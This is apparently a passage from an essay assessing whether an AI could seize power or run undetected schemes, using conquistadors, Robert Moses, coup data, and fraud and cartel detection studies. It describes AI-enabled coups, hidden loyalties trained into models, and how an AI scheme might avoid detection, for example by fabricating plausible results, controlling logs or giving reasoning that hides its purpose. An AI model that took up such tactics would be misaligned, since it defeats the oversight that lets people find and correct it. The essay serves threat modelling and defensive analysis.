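Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment, and the training to use it, could have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Spaniards' other advantage was experience. They had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, while the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with anyone like them.

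The historian Matthew Restall partly supports this in the 2003 book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, arguing that Cortés mostly followed routines that earlier conquistadors had developed, such as seizing the local ruler, and was not an exceptional genius. If so, his advantage came less from general cleverness than from tricks the other side hadn't seen, and such an advantage can disappear once people know what to expect. When American warships arrived in 1853 to force Japan to open its ports, the Dutch had already warned the Japanese government. The shogun kept away from the expedition's commander. Japan had to accept unfavourable treaties, but the Americans didn't take over the country.

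Some military historians think the gap in equipment was much larger than Kokotajlo allows. John Guilmartin, who studied the conquest of Peru, emphasised horses and steel weapons, which were old in Europe but new to the Incas. Kokotajlo replies that many Spaniards in Mexico gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. That is a reasonable point about armour, but the Aztecs had no equivalent of a cavalry charge.

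Disease is a bigger problem for the argument. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed the emperor's successor and much of the population. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the throne just before Pizarro arrived. When readers pointed this out, Kokotajlo added that the conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. He later read three long history books on the subject and withdrew the qualification.

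This seems at least partly justified for Mexico. Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and made an alliance with Tlaxcala before smallpox arrived. Kokotajlo estimates that Tenochtitlan had about a thousand times as many troops as Cortés did when he landed, so even if half of them had died, they would still have outnumbered him 500 to one. But an epidemic that kills rulers and commanders does more damage than one that kills the same number of ordinary soldiers. The qualified claim fits Peru better, because Pizarro depended on the civil war for allies. Afonso had neither a plague nor a civil war to help him, but he was taking ports, where Portugal's better warships gave him the greatest advantage.

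#### The allies' own aims

Restall and other historians also object to the idea that a few hundred Spaniards defeated an empire. Mexico consisted of many rival states, and the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. They saw the Spaniards as useful foreign soldiers in a local war. By Kokotajlo's own figures, the Aztec side had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors at the final siege, so the siege was between two coalitions of roughly similar size.

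That makes the victory less surprising, but not the fact that the Spaniards ended up ruling their allies. They had supplied only about 1% of the winning army, and their rule violated treaties they had signed. This is the best part of Kokotajlo's case, since an AI might also join a human faction as its adviser and end up in charge. However, the Spaniards needed decades to establish control. They relied on local nobles to govern for them, many more settlers came from Spain, and further epidemics killed most of the population that might have resisted.

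#### Whether three successes are a fair sample

Kokotajlo denies choosing only the cases that fit. He argues that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so he didn't pick them from a long list of empires that Spain mostly failed to conquer. He also predicted that the same period would contain a third example, then looked for one and found Afonso. The prediction deserves some credit, but anyone who looks for successful conquerors will find some. The cases also weren't independent, because Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done.

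When asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of hunger or other causes. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four reached Mexico. The Mapuche in southern Chile kept most of their land until the nineteenth century. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, which left rival merchants a route through the Red Sea.

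The successful commanders did not keep their power for long. Cortés had lost control of Mexico's government by 1526, the Portuguese king replaced Afonso in 1515, and rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541. Spain and Portugal kept the territory for centuries because they controlled the ships, the reinforcements and the legal titles. An AI that won power through a company or a government could face the same problem if its operator could still replace it or switch it off.

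### Robert Moses in New York

Robert Moses kept power for far longer, and used mostly legal means. He never won an election, and lost the 1934 race for governor of New York by about 800,000 votes. Yet for decades he decided which bridges, motorways and parks New York would build, and he once held twelve public posts at the same time. In his 1974 biography, *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro attributes much of this to Moses's skill at writing laws.

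In 1924 Moses drafted the law that created the Long Island State Park Commission, and then became its president. The president's term was six years, while the governor's was two, and a governor had to bring formal charges to dismiss the president. The law also allowed the commission to "appropriate" land. Few legislators realised that, under an older law, the word meant officials could take the land first and settle the price later.

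Moses's most effective work concerned the Triborough Bridge Authority, which the state had set up in 1933 to build a bridge connecting three parts of New York City. The authority sold bonds, repaid them from tolls, and was supposed to close once it had paid off its debt. In the late 1930s Moses drafted amendments that made it nearly permanent.

1. The authority could issue new bonds to replace old ones, so it never had to finish repaying its debt.
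2. The authority could write its own powers into its contracts with the people who bought the bonds. The US Constitution forbids states to pass laws that weaken existing contracts, so neither the city nor the state could remove those powers without the bondholders' consent.

The tolls then paid for expansion. If a bridge earned $10 million a year more than it cost to run, the authority could borrow about $200 million against that income at 4% interest over 40 years. Moses could spend the loan on another toll bridge without asking elected officials for money, and most of them wanted the projects he offered. Caro writes that the authority also gave legal fees, insurance commissions and construction contracts to people whose support it needed.

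In 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt's administration tried to force Moses out of the authority by threatening to withhold federal money from its bridge. Moses told the newspapers about the threat, the public took his side, and the administration gave up.

Moses held power for 44 years, until he faced someone who could get around his defences. He had often got his way by threatening to resign, but in 1962 Governor Nelson Rockefeller accepted his resignation from the state parks posts. In 1968 Rockefeller merged the bridge authority into a larger transport agency. The bondholders' contracts should have prevented this, but they protected Moses only as long as somebody was willing to enforce them. Chase Manhattan, which the governor's brother David ran, was responsible for defending the bondholders' rights. The bank sued, then settled.

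Some historians, including Kenneth Jackson, think Caro exaggerated how much depended on Moses, because other American cities built similar roads at the time, largely with federal money. That is a fair objection to crediting Moses with the roads, but it doesn't explain how an unelected official kept power under so many mayors and governors. Moses is also an extreme case, and nobody has counted the officials who tried something similar and failed.

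Moses resembles a moderately superhuman AI more than Cortés does, because his advantage was that he could read and write rules better than the legislators who voted on them. Language models can already do much of this work. But Moses also needed a governor who trusted him to draft the bills, and an AI would need a person to hold the office that its bill created. Legislators can now ask their own AI what an obscure clause does before they vote, as Schneier suggested.

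### How often coups succeed

Cortés and Moses are famous because they succeeded. Data on coups are more useful for estimating the chance of success because they include failed attempts. For *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne combined 14 earlier lists of coups and checked the events against news reports. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the head of government. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

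The updated totals in the table come from *Coups and regimes*, which uses the same dataset. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* dates the successes to 1950–2024. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois has a separate count that also includes conspiracies.

| Dataset | Events | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
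| The same dataset, updated to 2024 | 491 | 245 | 49.9% |
| Cline Center, 1945–early 2026, without conspiracies | 880 | 472 | 54% |
| Cline Center, with conspiracies | 1,161 | 472 | 41% |

Powell and Thyne leave out plots that never became open attempts because governments sometimes invent such plots to justify repression. But real plots that collapsed are failures too, and the table shows how much they matter. Nobody knows how many more collapsed without leaving a trace.

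About half of coup attempts succeeded, but a typical conspirator may not have an even chance. *Coups and regimes* points out that plotters mostly act when they expect to win. Attempts took place in only about 4% of country-years (one country observed for one year). The plotters were also insiders by definition, and many already commanded troops. An AI or a hedge fund manager starting from outside the state would have a much lower chance.

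A coup's success also means less than it seems to, because it requires only a week in power. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) lists Burkina Faso twice among the countries where soldiers have seized power since 2020. The leader of its first coup in 2022 lasted eight months before other officers removed him. Niger's military government, which took power in 2023, had to fight soldiers in its own capital for several hours in August 2026, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026).

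Coups have become rarer as well. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports about a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s and four or five a year since 2010. Very few took place in established democracies.

### What officers expect other officers to do

For *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts and interviewed participants for 300 hours to find out why about half of the attempts fail. He argues that a coup is mainly a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do whatever the other officers will do, rather than a contest decided by troop numbers or public support.

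Suppose that officers on the winning side of a coup attempt keep their posts, those on the losing side go to prison, and nobody cares much which side wins. Each officer will then join the coup if it seems more likely than not to succeed. If they all put its chances at 45%, they stay loyal and it fails. Raising that estimate to 55% makes them all join, and the coup succeeds, even if neither side had gained any soldiers beforehand.

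Plotters often seize the main radio station first, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* describes, because a broadcast lets every officer know that every other officer has heard the same announcement. According to Australian Outlook, Singh calls this "making a fact", because announcing that the coup has already won can make it true. This also helps explain why most coups involve little fighting, and why senior officers succeed more often than junior ones.

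In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz doubts that control of information matters this much. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, soldiers took over the state broadcaster, but the attempt failed after President Erdoğan reached the public through a video call. Rabinowitz also suggests that people may believe plotters only when the government has already lost the army's respect, which would make the broadcast less important than it looks. In a 1967 attempt in Ghana that Singh considers nearly successful, loyal officers arrested the plotters.

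Singh answers that the quality of the message matters as well as control of the transmitter. In August 1991 the Soviet Union's most senior officers backed a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, but they failed to convince the rest of the army that they had won, and the coup collapsed after three days. Singh's explanation is plausible but hard to test, because it is easy to decide after a coup has failed that its message must have been poor.

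If Singh is even partly right, a modest advantage in persuasion could have a very large effect during a coup. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) warns that AI is already helping to spread false information during such crises. But a government can use the same tools to convince officers that the coup is failing, and it usually has an initial advantage because officers expect the government to survive.

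### Coups that need fewer people

None of these people could have taken power without human followers, and the followers had aims of their own.

| Case | Whose cooperation was essential | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Cortés | Tlaxcalans and other allies | An end to Aztec domination |
| Pizarro | Inca nobles and generals | Victory over rivals in the civil war |
| Afonso | Portuguese crews and local allies | Pay, plunder and protection from local enemies |
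| Moses | Governors, mayors, banks and builders | Finished projects, safe interest and contracts |
| Coup leaders | Other officers | To be on the winning side |

Followers limit what a strategist can do, because they can refuse, demand a share of the gains or warn others. As long as an AI needs followers, it can carry out only the plans it can persuade them to help with, even if it excels at the "strategizing" that Bostrom described.

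*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines how this limit could disappear. It is mainly about people such as a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company using AI to seize power, rather than AI acting for itself. It identifies three new risks.

The first is that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a leader now needs. Soldiers in established democracies rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Machines that all obeyed one person would not face Singh's coordination problem, in which each soldier has to guess what the others will do. The leader would not need to replace every soldier, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the army stayed out of it. The AI would not need to be better than people at strategy for any of this.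 *Gradual Disempowerment* also bases its argument on a loss of dependence on people, but here someone exploits that loss deliberately.

The second risk is hidden loyalties. A developer could train AI systems to appear to serve an institution while secretly serving one person. If those systems helped to build the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on, eventually to systems that the army or the civil service uses. In 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover, but it worries that a company far ahead of everyone else might be the only one able to inspect its own systems properly.

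The third risk is exclusive access to superior abilities, including strategy, persuasion and hacking. This risk is the most relevant to what a better strategist could do, but Forethought assumes AI that clearly surpasses top experts and may run in millions of copies. A moderate lead would help much less, particularly if opponents had systems nearly as good. Forethought also says it is unclear how large an advantage AI will have in politics and persuasion.

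These risks make one another worse. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could have every copy tell them at the same time that a coup had already succeeded. An adviser only slightly more persuasive than a radio announcer might be enough for the coup to succeed, because each officer would trust it and know that the others were hearing the same thing.

Forethought recommends buying military AI from several independent suppliers, making sure no one person can command enough of it to stage a coup, letting outside auditors look for hidden loyalties, and sharing strategic abilities widely. A leader who wanted to seize power might try to remove these protections first. Forethought replies that some would be hard to remove, such as contract terms that a government can't change without the AI company's agreement.

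Moses similarly used contracts to put his authority beyond the reach of elected officials. The contracts held for about three decades, until the bank that was supposed to enforce them chose to settle instead. An AI company that depended on government orders, or whose head was part of the plot, might make the same choice much sooner.

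## How exploitation was detected, and how long it took

Safeguards against a seizure of power, like rules against fraud or market manipulation, help only if somebody notices a breach in time. Researchers have studied detection most closely in corporate fraud, price-fixing and share trading. In all three, official inspectors make fewer of the discoveries than one might expect.

### Who exposes fraud

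In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, discarded those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud. In about 30% of cases the company revealed it, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis, and in the other 152 cases someone else did.

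| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of particular industries | 13% |
| External auditors | 10.5% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Employees expose the most frauds because they see the evidence in their ordinary work, while the SEC has to search thousands of companies for it. Rewards also encourage them to report. American law gives people who report fraud against the government, including much healthcare fraud, 15–30% of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Without a reward, reporting often harms the person who does it. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said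 that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients were exposed by someone else.

When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24%. Reporters have more to gain from a famous company's downfall than from a small accounting scandal.

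Ordinary workplace fraud follows a similar pattern. In ACFE's 2026 survey, the typical case ran for 12 months. Tips led to 43% of discoveries, internal audits to 15%, reviews by managers to 13% and external audits to about 3%. About a third of the tips came from outsiders, mostly customers and suppliers.

Frauds by owners and executives typically lasted 23 months, compared with eight months for those by ordinary employees. Longer frauds also caused larger losses, with a median of $40,000 for those that ended within six months and $1.1 million for those that ran for more than five years. Some of that difference probably arises because people who can steal large sums are also better placed to hide the theft.

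### The frauds that nobody finds

These figures cover only frauds that came to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many went undetected. Andersen had audited Enron, and after Enron's accounting fraud was exposed in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to check the books thoroughly, and journalists and short sellers were looking for the next Enron.

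The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Suppose that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. Then

share normally detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate at former Andersen clients.

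If investigators found fraud at 1% of the other companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients, normal scrutiny would be catching one fraud in three. The actual ratio ranged from 29% for frauds that auditors uncovered to 52% for cases that led to SEC enforcement. The economists' best estimate is 33% (95% confidence interval 24–45%). They conclude that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

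The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies, and the evidence supports this. They looked no more fraudulent on eight measures from 1998 to 2000, and the two groups had similar rates of exposed fraud again in 2004–2006, when the special attention had faded. The estimate also assumes that the extra scrutiny found every fraud, which is much less believable. If it missed some, normal scrutiny catches less than a third. The samples are small, with only 21 frauds in the group that auditors uncovered, and nearly all the cases ended in settlements without a finding of guilt.

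### Estimating a detection rate from caught cartels

A detection rate is the chance that somebody discovers an ongoing exploitation in a given year. Most estimates are for cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. Bryant and Eckard (1991) estimated in *Price Fixing* that American authorities had at most a 13–17% chance of catching a price-fixing conspiracy in a given year.

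The data cover only cartels that the authorities caught. The method assumes that a cartel's risk of ending in any given year does not depend on its age. The yearly rate λ (lambda) is then one divided by the average duration in years, and the share of cartels that survive for *t* years is e^(−λt).

At a rate of 15% a year, the average duration is 1/0.15, or about 6.7 years. About 64% (e^(−0.45)) are still running after three years, half after 4.6 years, and 22% after ten.

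Other economists have since applied the method elsewhere. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) reviews several of the results, and *Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026) adds one for Peru. *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* (Harrington and Wei) cites another for developing countries.

| Cartels caught in | Estimated rate per year |
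|---|---|
| United States, 1961–1988 | 13–17% |
| European Union, 1969–2007 | About 13% |
| Spain, 2011–2018 | 10.7% |
| More than 20 developing countries, 1995–2013 | 24% |
| Peru, 1992–2024 | 18–31% |

#### Why these rates mislead

Harrington and Wei point out that a cartel can end because the authorities discover it or because its members fall out. The average duration of caught cartels depends only on the two risks combined, so it can't show how large each one is. If 5% of cartels are discovered each year and 10% collapse by themselves, the caught ones will have lasted 6.7 years on average, and the authorities will eventually catch a third of all cartels. If 14% are discovered and 1% collapse, the average is still 6.7 years, but the authorities will catch 93%. Many economists have nevertheless treated 15% as the yearly chance of being caught, and Harrington and Wei admit that one of them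 did too.

Cartels were legal in Finland until the 1990s, and more than 900 registered with the government, so we can see how often they collapsed without being prosecuted. According to the American Economic Association, an existing cartel had an 80–90% chance of continuing from one year to the next. That means 10–20% ended each year, about the same as the combined rate for illegal cartels in America and Europe. If illegal cartels are just as likely to collapse on their own, the authorities could account for very little of the 15%.

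Differences between cartels cause a further error in either direction. If cartels differ mainly in how easy they are to discover, the caught ones are unusually short-lived, because well-hidden cartels last longer. The caught ones are unusually long-lived if the main difference is stability, because fragile cartels disappear before anybody investigates. Harrington and Wei found that this bias was probably modest for American cartels and estimated the combined rate at 17%. Real durations are probably longer than the official ones, because official start dates usually mark the earliest surviving evidence.

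*A Tip of the Iceberg?* (2013) uses a method from ecology, rather than cartel durations, to estimate what share of companies in cartels the authorities discover. If biologists mark and release 100 fish and find 15 of them in the next catch, they can infer that a catch takes about 15% of the fish in the lake. Here the marked fish are companies already convicted, and the recaptured ones are those convicted again. The resulting estimate is less than a fifth. But convicted companies aren't typical, because some give up price-fixing and the authorities may watch the others more closely.

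These errors affect penalties. According to García-Verdugo and colleagues, a fine deters a cartel only if it is at least the cartel's yearly illegal profit divided by the yearly chance of detection. A cartel that gains $10 million a year should therefore face a fine of at least $40 million if the chance is 25%, but $200 million if it is 5%. Peru's official guidelines have assumed a 26–54% chance of detection since 2021. The midpoint of Galano and García Oré's estimate is 25%, and they regard even that as an upper limit.

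### Manipulated closing prices

The lowest detection estimate comes from stock exchanges, although computers monitor every trade there. Fund managers and others sometimes buy shares just before the close to raise the day's final price, which many funds and contracts use. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, estimated that this affects about 1% of closing prices on four American and Canadian exchanges, and that for every prosecuted case, another 308 to 326 went undetected or unprosecuted.

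One method jointly estimates who manipulates and who gets caught. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, half are clever, and each half contains ten manipulators. The authorities catch nine of the less clever manipulators but only one of the clever ones, so a simple count finds ten manipulators instead of 20. Manipulators in this example are also unusually willing to take risks, and each half has ten risk-takers. Nine of the risk-takers in the less clever half turned out to be manipulators. Applying the same proportion to the clever half suggests a total of 18. The estimate depends on finding a trait that predicts manipulation but doesn't affect detection, which is hard to be sure of in real markets.

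The estimate also applies to each instance of manipulation rather than each person. If each manipulated closing price had an independent chance of about 1 in 318 of leading to prosecution, someone who manipulated 100 closing prices would have a 27% chance of being prosecuted at least once. Investigators who catch a trader once also search the trader's earlier records, so one detected instance can expose a long history of manipulation.

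### Madoff's fraud

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. He claimed to buy shares in large American companies and to limit the risk with options that would pay out if a share index fell. He supposedly paid for these by selling other options on the index, which meant giving up any large gains.

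In 1999 Harry Markopolos worked for a rival firm in Boston that wanted to offer an investment similar to Madoff's. He tried to reproduce Madoff's results, concluded that they were impossible, and took his reasons to the SEC in 2000. He sent further warnings in 2001, 2005, 2007 and 2008. The 2005 memo, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs.

His main argument was that the strategy could limit losses but not avoid them. Suppose an investor holds $100 of shares, with options that cap both the monthly loss and the monthly gain at $2. The investor loses only $2 if the market falls by 10%, but still loses $1 if it falls by 1%. American share prices fall in roughly one month in three, so Madoff should have had dozens of losing months. One of the main funds that invested with him reported only seven in fourteen and a half years. Even a manager who timed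 the market well enough to have an 85% chance of a gain each month would have about one chance in 300,000 of so few losses.

Markopolos also calculated that there weren't enough index options in existence to protect the billions of dollars Madoff managed. And Madoff let the funds that brought him investors keep the large fees that a successful manager would normally charge. Markopolos thought that Madoff's brokerage might be trading ahead of its customers' orders, but that the whole business was much more likely to be a Ponzi scheme.

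#### Why the examinations failed

The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. The agency did not properly check in any of them whether his trades had taken place.

- In 1992 the SEC suspected that a firm that passed its clients' money to Madoff was a Ponzi scheme. Madoff returned the money, and nobody checked where he had got it.
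- In 2004 and 2005 two SEC offices examined Madoff without knowing about each other, until Madoff told them.
- Their staff were mostly inexperienced and looked for trading ahead of customers, the offence they knew best. They drafted a request for independent trading records but never sent it, because reviewing the records would have taken too long.
- Markopolos's 2005 memo led to an investigation, but its staff distrusted him as a competitor who might want a reward.

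In 2006 Madoff gave investigators the number of his account at the Depository Trust Company, which records who owns American shares, and expected them to expose him within days. They never obtained the records that would have exposed him. On 31 January 2005 the account held less than $18 million of the relevant shares, while one client's statement alone showed about $2.5 billion. The inspector general found no evidence of bribery.

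The financial crisis ended Madoff's fraud in December 2008. Investors asked for about $7 billion back, he didn't have it, and he confessed to his sons, who told the authorities. The employees who had been inventing trades for years had kept quiet.

Investors' statements showed about $65 billion, most of it imaginary profit. The investors had lost somewhat less than $20 billion of the money they had put in. A court-appointed trustee recovered more than $14 billion, including $5 billion from the estate of one investor who had withdrawn far more than he had deposited. The estate gave up another $2.2 billion to a separate Justice Department fund. By the end of 2024, the fund had paid about $4.3 billion to roughly 41,000 people, bringing their total recovery to almost 94% of their losses, without interest. So much was recoverable because most of the money had gone to other investors, whose withdrawals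 were on record.

### The rigging of Libor

Markopolos proved with mathematics alone that something was wrong. Statistics raised suspicions that bankers were rigging Libor, but investigators needed private messages to prove it.

Libor, the London interbank offered rate, was supposed to measure how much large banks paid to borrow from one another. Each working day, each bank on a panel estimated its own borrowing costs. The US dollar panel had 16 banks for most of the period. The calculation left out the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight. Contracts covering more than $300 trillion depended on the result.

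Banks had two reasons to misstate their borrowing costs. During the financial crisis, a low estimate made a bank look healthier. At other times, a bank's traders held contracts that gained if Libor was slightly higher or lower, and they asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to raise or lower them.

In May 2008 the Wall Street Journal reported that several banks' estimates of their borrowing costs were much lower than the price of insuring their debts against default implied. But insurance prices were also unusual during the crisis, and banks were lending to one another so little that even an honest estimate was partly a guess. Later that year the economist Rosa Abrantes-Metz and three colleagues found odd patterns in individual banks' estimates, but concluded that the evidence didn't fit an effective manipulation of Libor's overall level. In 2010 Connan Snider and Thomas Youle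 found that estimates clustered near the cut-off points, where they could best influence the average, a pattern that pointed to the traders' motive.

The changes traders requested could be too small for statistics to detect. If one of the eight middle banks raised its estimate by 0.01 percentage points, Libor rose by 0.00125 points. For a trader with contracts on $100 billion over three months, that was worth about $312,500. Ordinary daily movements in rates were often far larger.

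The traders' messages were much clearer evidence. Britain's financial regulator found that Barclays traders had made 257 requests for favourable submissions between 2005 and 2009, and later documented about 2,000 at UBS. One trader promised a colleague a bottle of champagne in thanks. Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million in 2012, and UBS about $1.5 billion later that year. By then, four years had passed since the newspaper's analysis and since a Barclays employee had told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by phone that the bank wasn't submitting an honest rate.

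The messages proved who had asked for what, and why. They didn't show how far Libor had moved, and they didn't always show that a submission was false, since a bank could reasonably have chosen any of several estimates. An American appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders in 2022 because prosecutors hadn't proved that the submissions were false. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, the best-known Libor trader. The trial judge had wrongly told the jury that a submission influenced by trading interests could not be genuine, when the jury should have decided that for itself.

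### When routine inspection works

Rivals, journalists, insiders and financial collapse did more than routine inspection to expose Madoff and the Libor traders. Outside researchers exposed Volkswagen, and Jane Street's own lawsuit led to the Indian inquiry. In JPMorgan's case, by contrast, market monitors noticed the payments to its power plants within months.

Those monitors had a record of every bid and payment, and JPMorgan couldn't alter it. Madoff's examiners relied on documents Madoff gave them, although an independent record existed. So detection depended less on outwitting the exploiter than on getting information the exploiter didn't control.

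### Detection without human accomplices

If an AI needed no human help, fewer people would be in a position to report its schemes. In ACFE's survey, 55% of tips came from employees, and those tips led to about 24% of all discoveries. Without employees' tips, the typical fraud would last nearly 16 months instead of 12, assuming other sources continued to detect fraud at the same rates. Without any tips, it would last 21 months. The 16-month estimate probably overstates the effect, because many of these employees were colleagues who noticed something odd, and most companies that use AI still have human staff.

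Accomplices may also be less likely to expose a fraud than people assume. ACFE found that frauds by three or more people typically lasted 12 months, the same as frauds by one person, although the groups stole almost six times as much. Madoff's staff had taken part in his fraud, so they could not have reported it without confessing.

Cartels are different because many authorities offer leniency, which reduces or waives the penalty for the first member to confess. According to the OECD, leniency has traditionally been the most important way to detect cartels. Leniency works only if confessing is safe. According to Galano and García Oré, Peru introduced a form of leniency in 1996 but received no applications while members still risked criminal prosecution. It abolished that risk in 2008, and the first application came in 2012. An AI that ran a scheme for one operator would have no partner with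 a reason to confess first.

Investigators would also lose personal clues. In ACFE's cases, 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, such as living beyond their means. An AI would not show that sign, though the person who receives the money might.

Customers, suppliers and rivals would still notice their own losses. This protects institutions well against a large scheme with a few big victims, but poorly against one that takes $30 from each of a million people, few of whom would bother to complain. Financial collapse would also expose fewer schemes, since a good strategist would avoid those that must eventually run out of money. An AI that knew Markopolos's argument could invent a believable number of losing months.

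Automated monitoring should improve. The OECD's *Detecting Cartels for Ex Officio Investigations* (2024) describes how AI gives authorities more opportunities to find cartels without waiting for someone to confess. Such tools could search millions of trades or tax returns for patterns, but the Libor case shows that a small manipulation can be profitable and still go unnoticed among ordinary price movements.

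Logs could be the largest gain for investigators. AI systems usually run on computers that can record their instructions, their messages and each action they take. In a scheme like the Libor traders', these logs could serve as evidence, as the traders' messages did, and could also cover decisions that a human trader would never have written down. But a model's written reasoning may leave out its real purpose, so investigators couldn't rely on that reasoning alone.

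Investigators could also rerun an AI's decision, which is impossible with a human suspect. Suppose an AI bought shares in the morning while holding options that would gain if the price later fell. Investigators could give the same model the same market data without the options and see whether it still bought the shares. If it usually didn't, the options were probably the reason. This would help establish intent, which is hard to do in manipulation cases, but it requires the exact version of the model and a full record of its inputs.

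Detection therefore depends largely on who keeps the logs. An operator who controls the only copy can delete or alter it, just as Madoff could fabricate account statements. A developer or cloud company that runs the model can keep a separate copy, but it needs a reason to check the logs, and investigators may need a court order to see them. If the operator runs a downloadable model on its own machines, there may be no outside copy.

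## How losses were stopped and rules repaired

After a scheme is discovered, somebody still has to stop the loss, recover the money and repair the rule that made the scheme possible. These steps can happen years apart and in any order, and some never happen.

The table covers ten cases from earlier sections. The delay runs from when the authorities first knew of the problem, or had a specific warning, to the main rule change.

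| Case | Start | Authorities aware or warned | Main rule change | Delay | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling | Summer 1992 | Summer 1992 | September 1992 | Weeks | 0% |
| California electricity | Summer 2000 | Summer 2000 | June 2001 | 1 year | Up to 67% of refunds claimed |
| JPMorgan | September 2010 | Within months | 2011 (first of several) | Under 1 year | 330% |
| Jane Street (alleged) | August 2023 | April 2024 | October 2025 | 1.5 years | Undecided |
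| Cash WinFall | 2005 | 2005 | 2011 | 6 years | 0% |
| Cum-ex, Germany | About 2001 | 2002 | 2012 | 10 years | 30–45% (disputed) |
| Volkswagen, US | 2009 | 2014 | September 2015 | Over 1 year | Unknown |
| Medicare Advantage | 2007 | By 2010 | 2024–2026 | 14 years | Unknown |
| Madoff | By 1992 | 1992 | 2009 | 17 years | Almost 94% |
| Libor | 2005 | 2008 | 2013 | 5 years | Unknown |

Some of these repairs were simple. India capped a trader's net position in index options during the day at 5,000 crore rupees, less than a sixth of the bet SEBI described. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the US Environmental Protection Agency warned carmakers to expect tests they couldn't predict.

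Stopping the losses, recovering the money and repairing the rules often happened separately. SEBI stopped Jane Street's trading before any court had decided who should keep the money. California changed its rules while JPMorgan was still exploiting them. Madoff's investors recovered most of their losses, although no regulator had stopped his fraud.

### Whether penalties are large enough to deter

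In 1968 the economist Gary Becker set out a condition for deterring a rational offender:

p × F > G,

where *p* is the chance of being caught and punished, *F* is the total penalty, including any profits the offender has to return, and *G* is the gain. The minimum cartel fine that García-Verdugo and colleagues calculate applies the same condition year by year.

Connor and Lande (2019), in *Does Crime Pay?*, applied this condition to price-fixing. They collected 1,705 estimates of how much cartels since 1700 had raised prices. The median was 23%. They assumed that the authorities catch and convict 25–30% of hidden cartels, which they considered a generous estimate. At those rates, the penalty for a typical cartel should be 77–92% of its affected sales. American sentencing guidelines are based on an assumed price increase of only 10%.

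Connor and Lande added up the penalties for 75 cartels punished in the United States, counting fines, payments to customers who sued, and executives' prison time, which they valued at $6 million a year. They compared the total with the penalty needed to deter a cartel, which is the harm divided by the chance of punishment. The penalties averaged 16–21% of that amount using mean overcharges and 9–12% using medians, and at most two of the 75 cartels received a large enough penalty. These percentages imply that the penalties equaled only about 36–70% of the overcharges, so the average cartel would have made money even if it had been certain of getting caught.

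The value of a year in prison is a guess, but it would have to exceed $4 billion to change the result. The overcharge estimates are a bigger weakness. The economists Marcel Boyer and Rachidi Kotchoni corrected an earlier version of the collection for bias and put the typical overcharge at about 16%. That would lower the required penalty by about 30%, far too little to close a fivefold gap.

Even inadequate penalties may have some effect. Legal cartels had a median overcharge of 27.5%, compared with 22% for cartels found guilty. Fear of discovery may have kept the illegal cartels from charging more, but the difference may also arise because legal cartels can enforce their agreements more easily.

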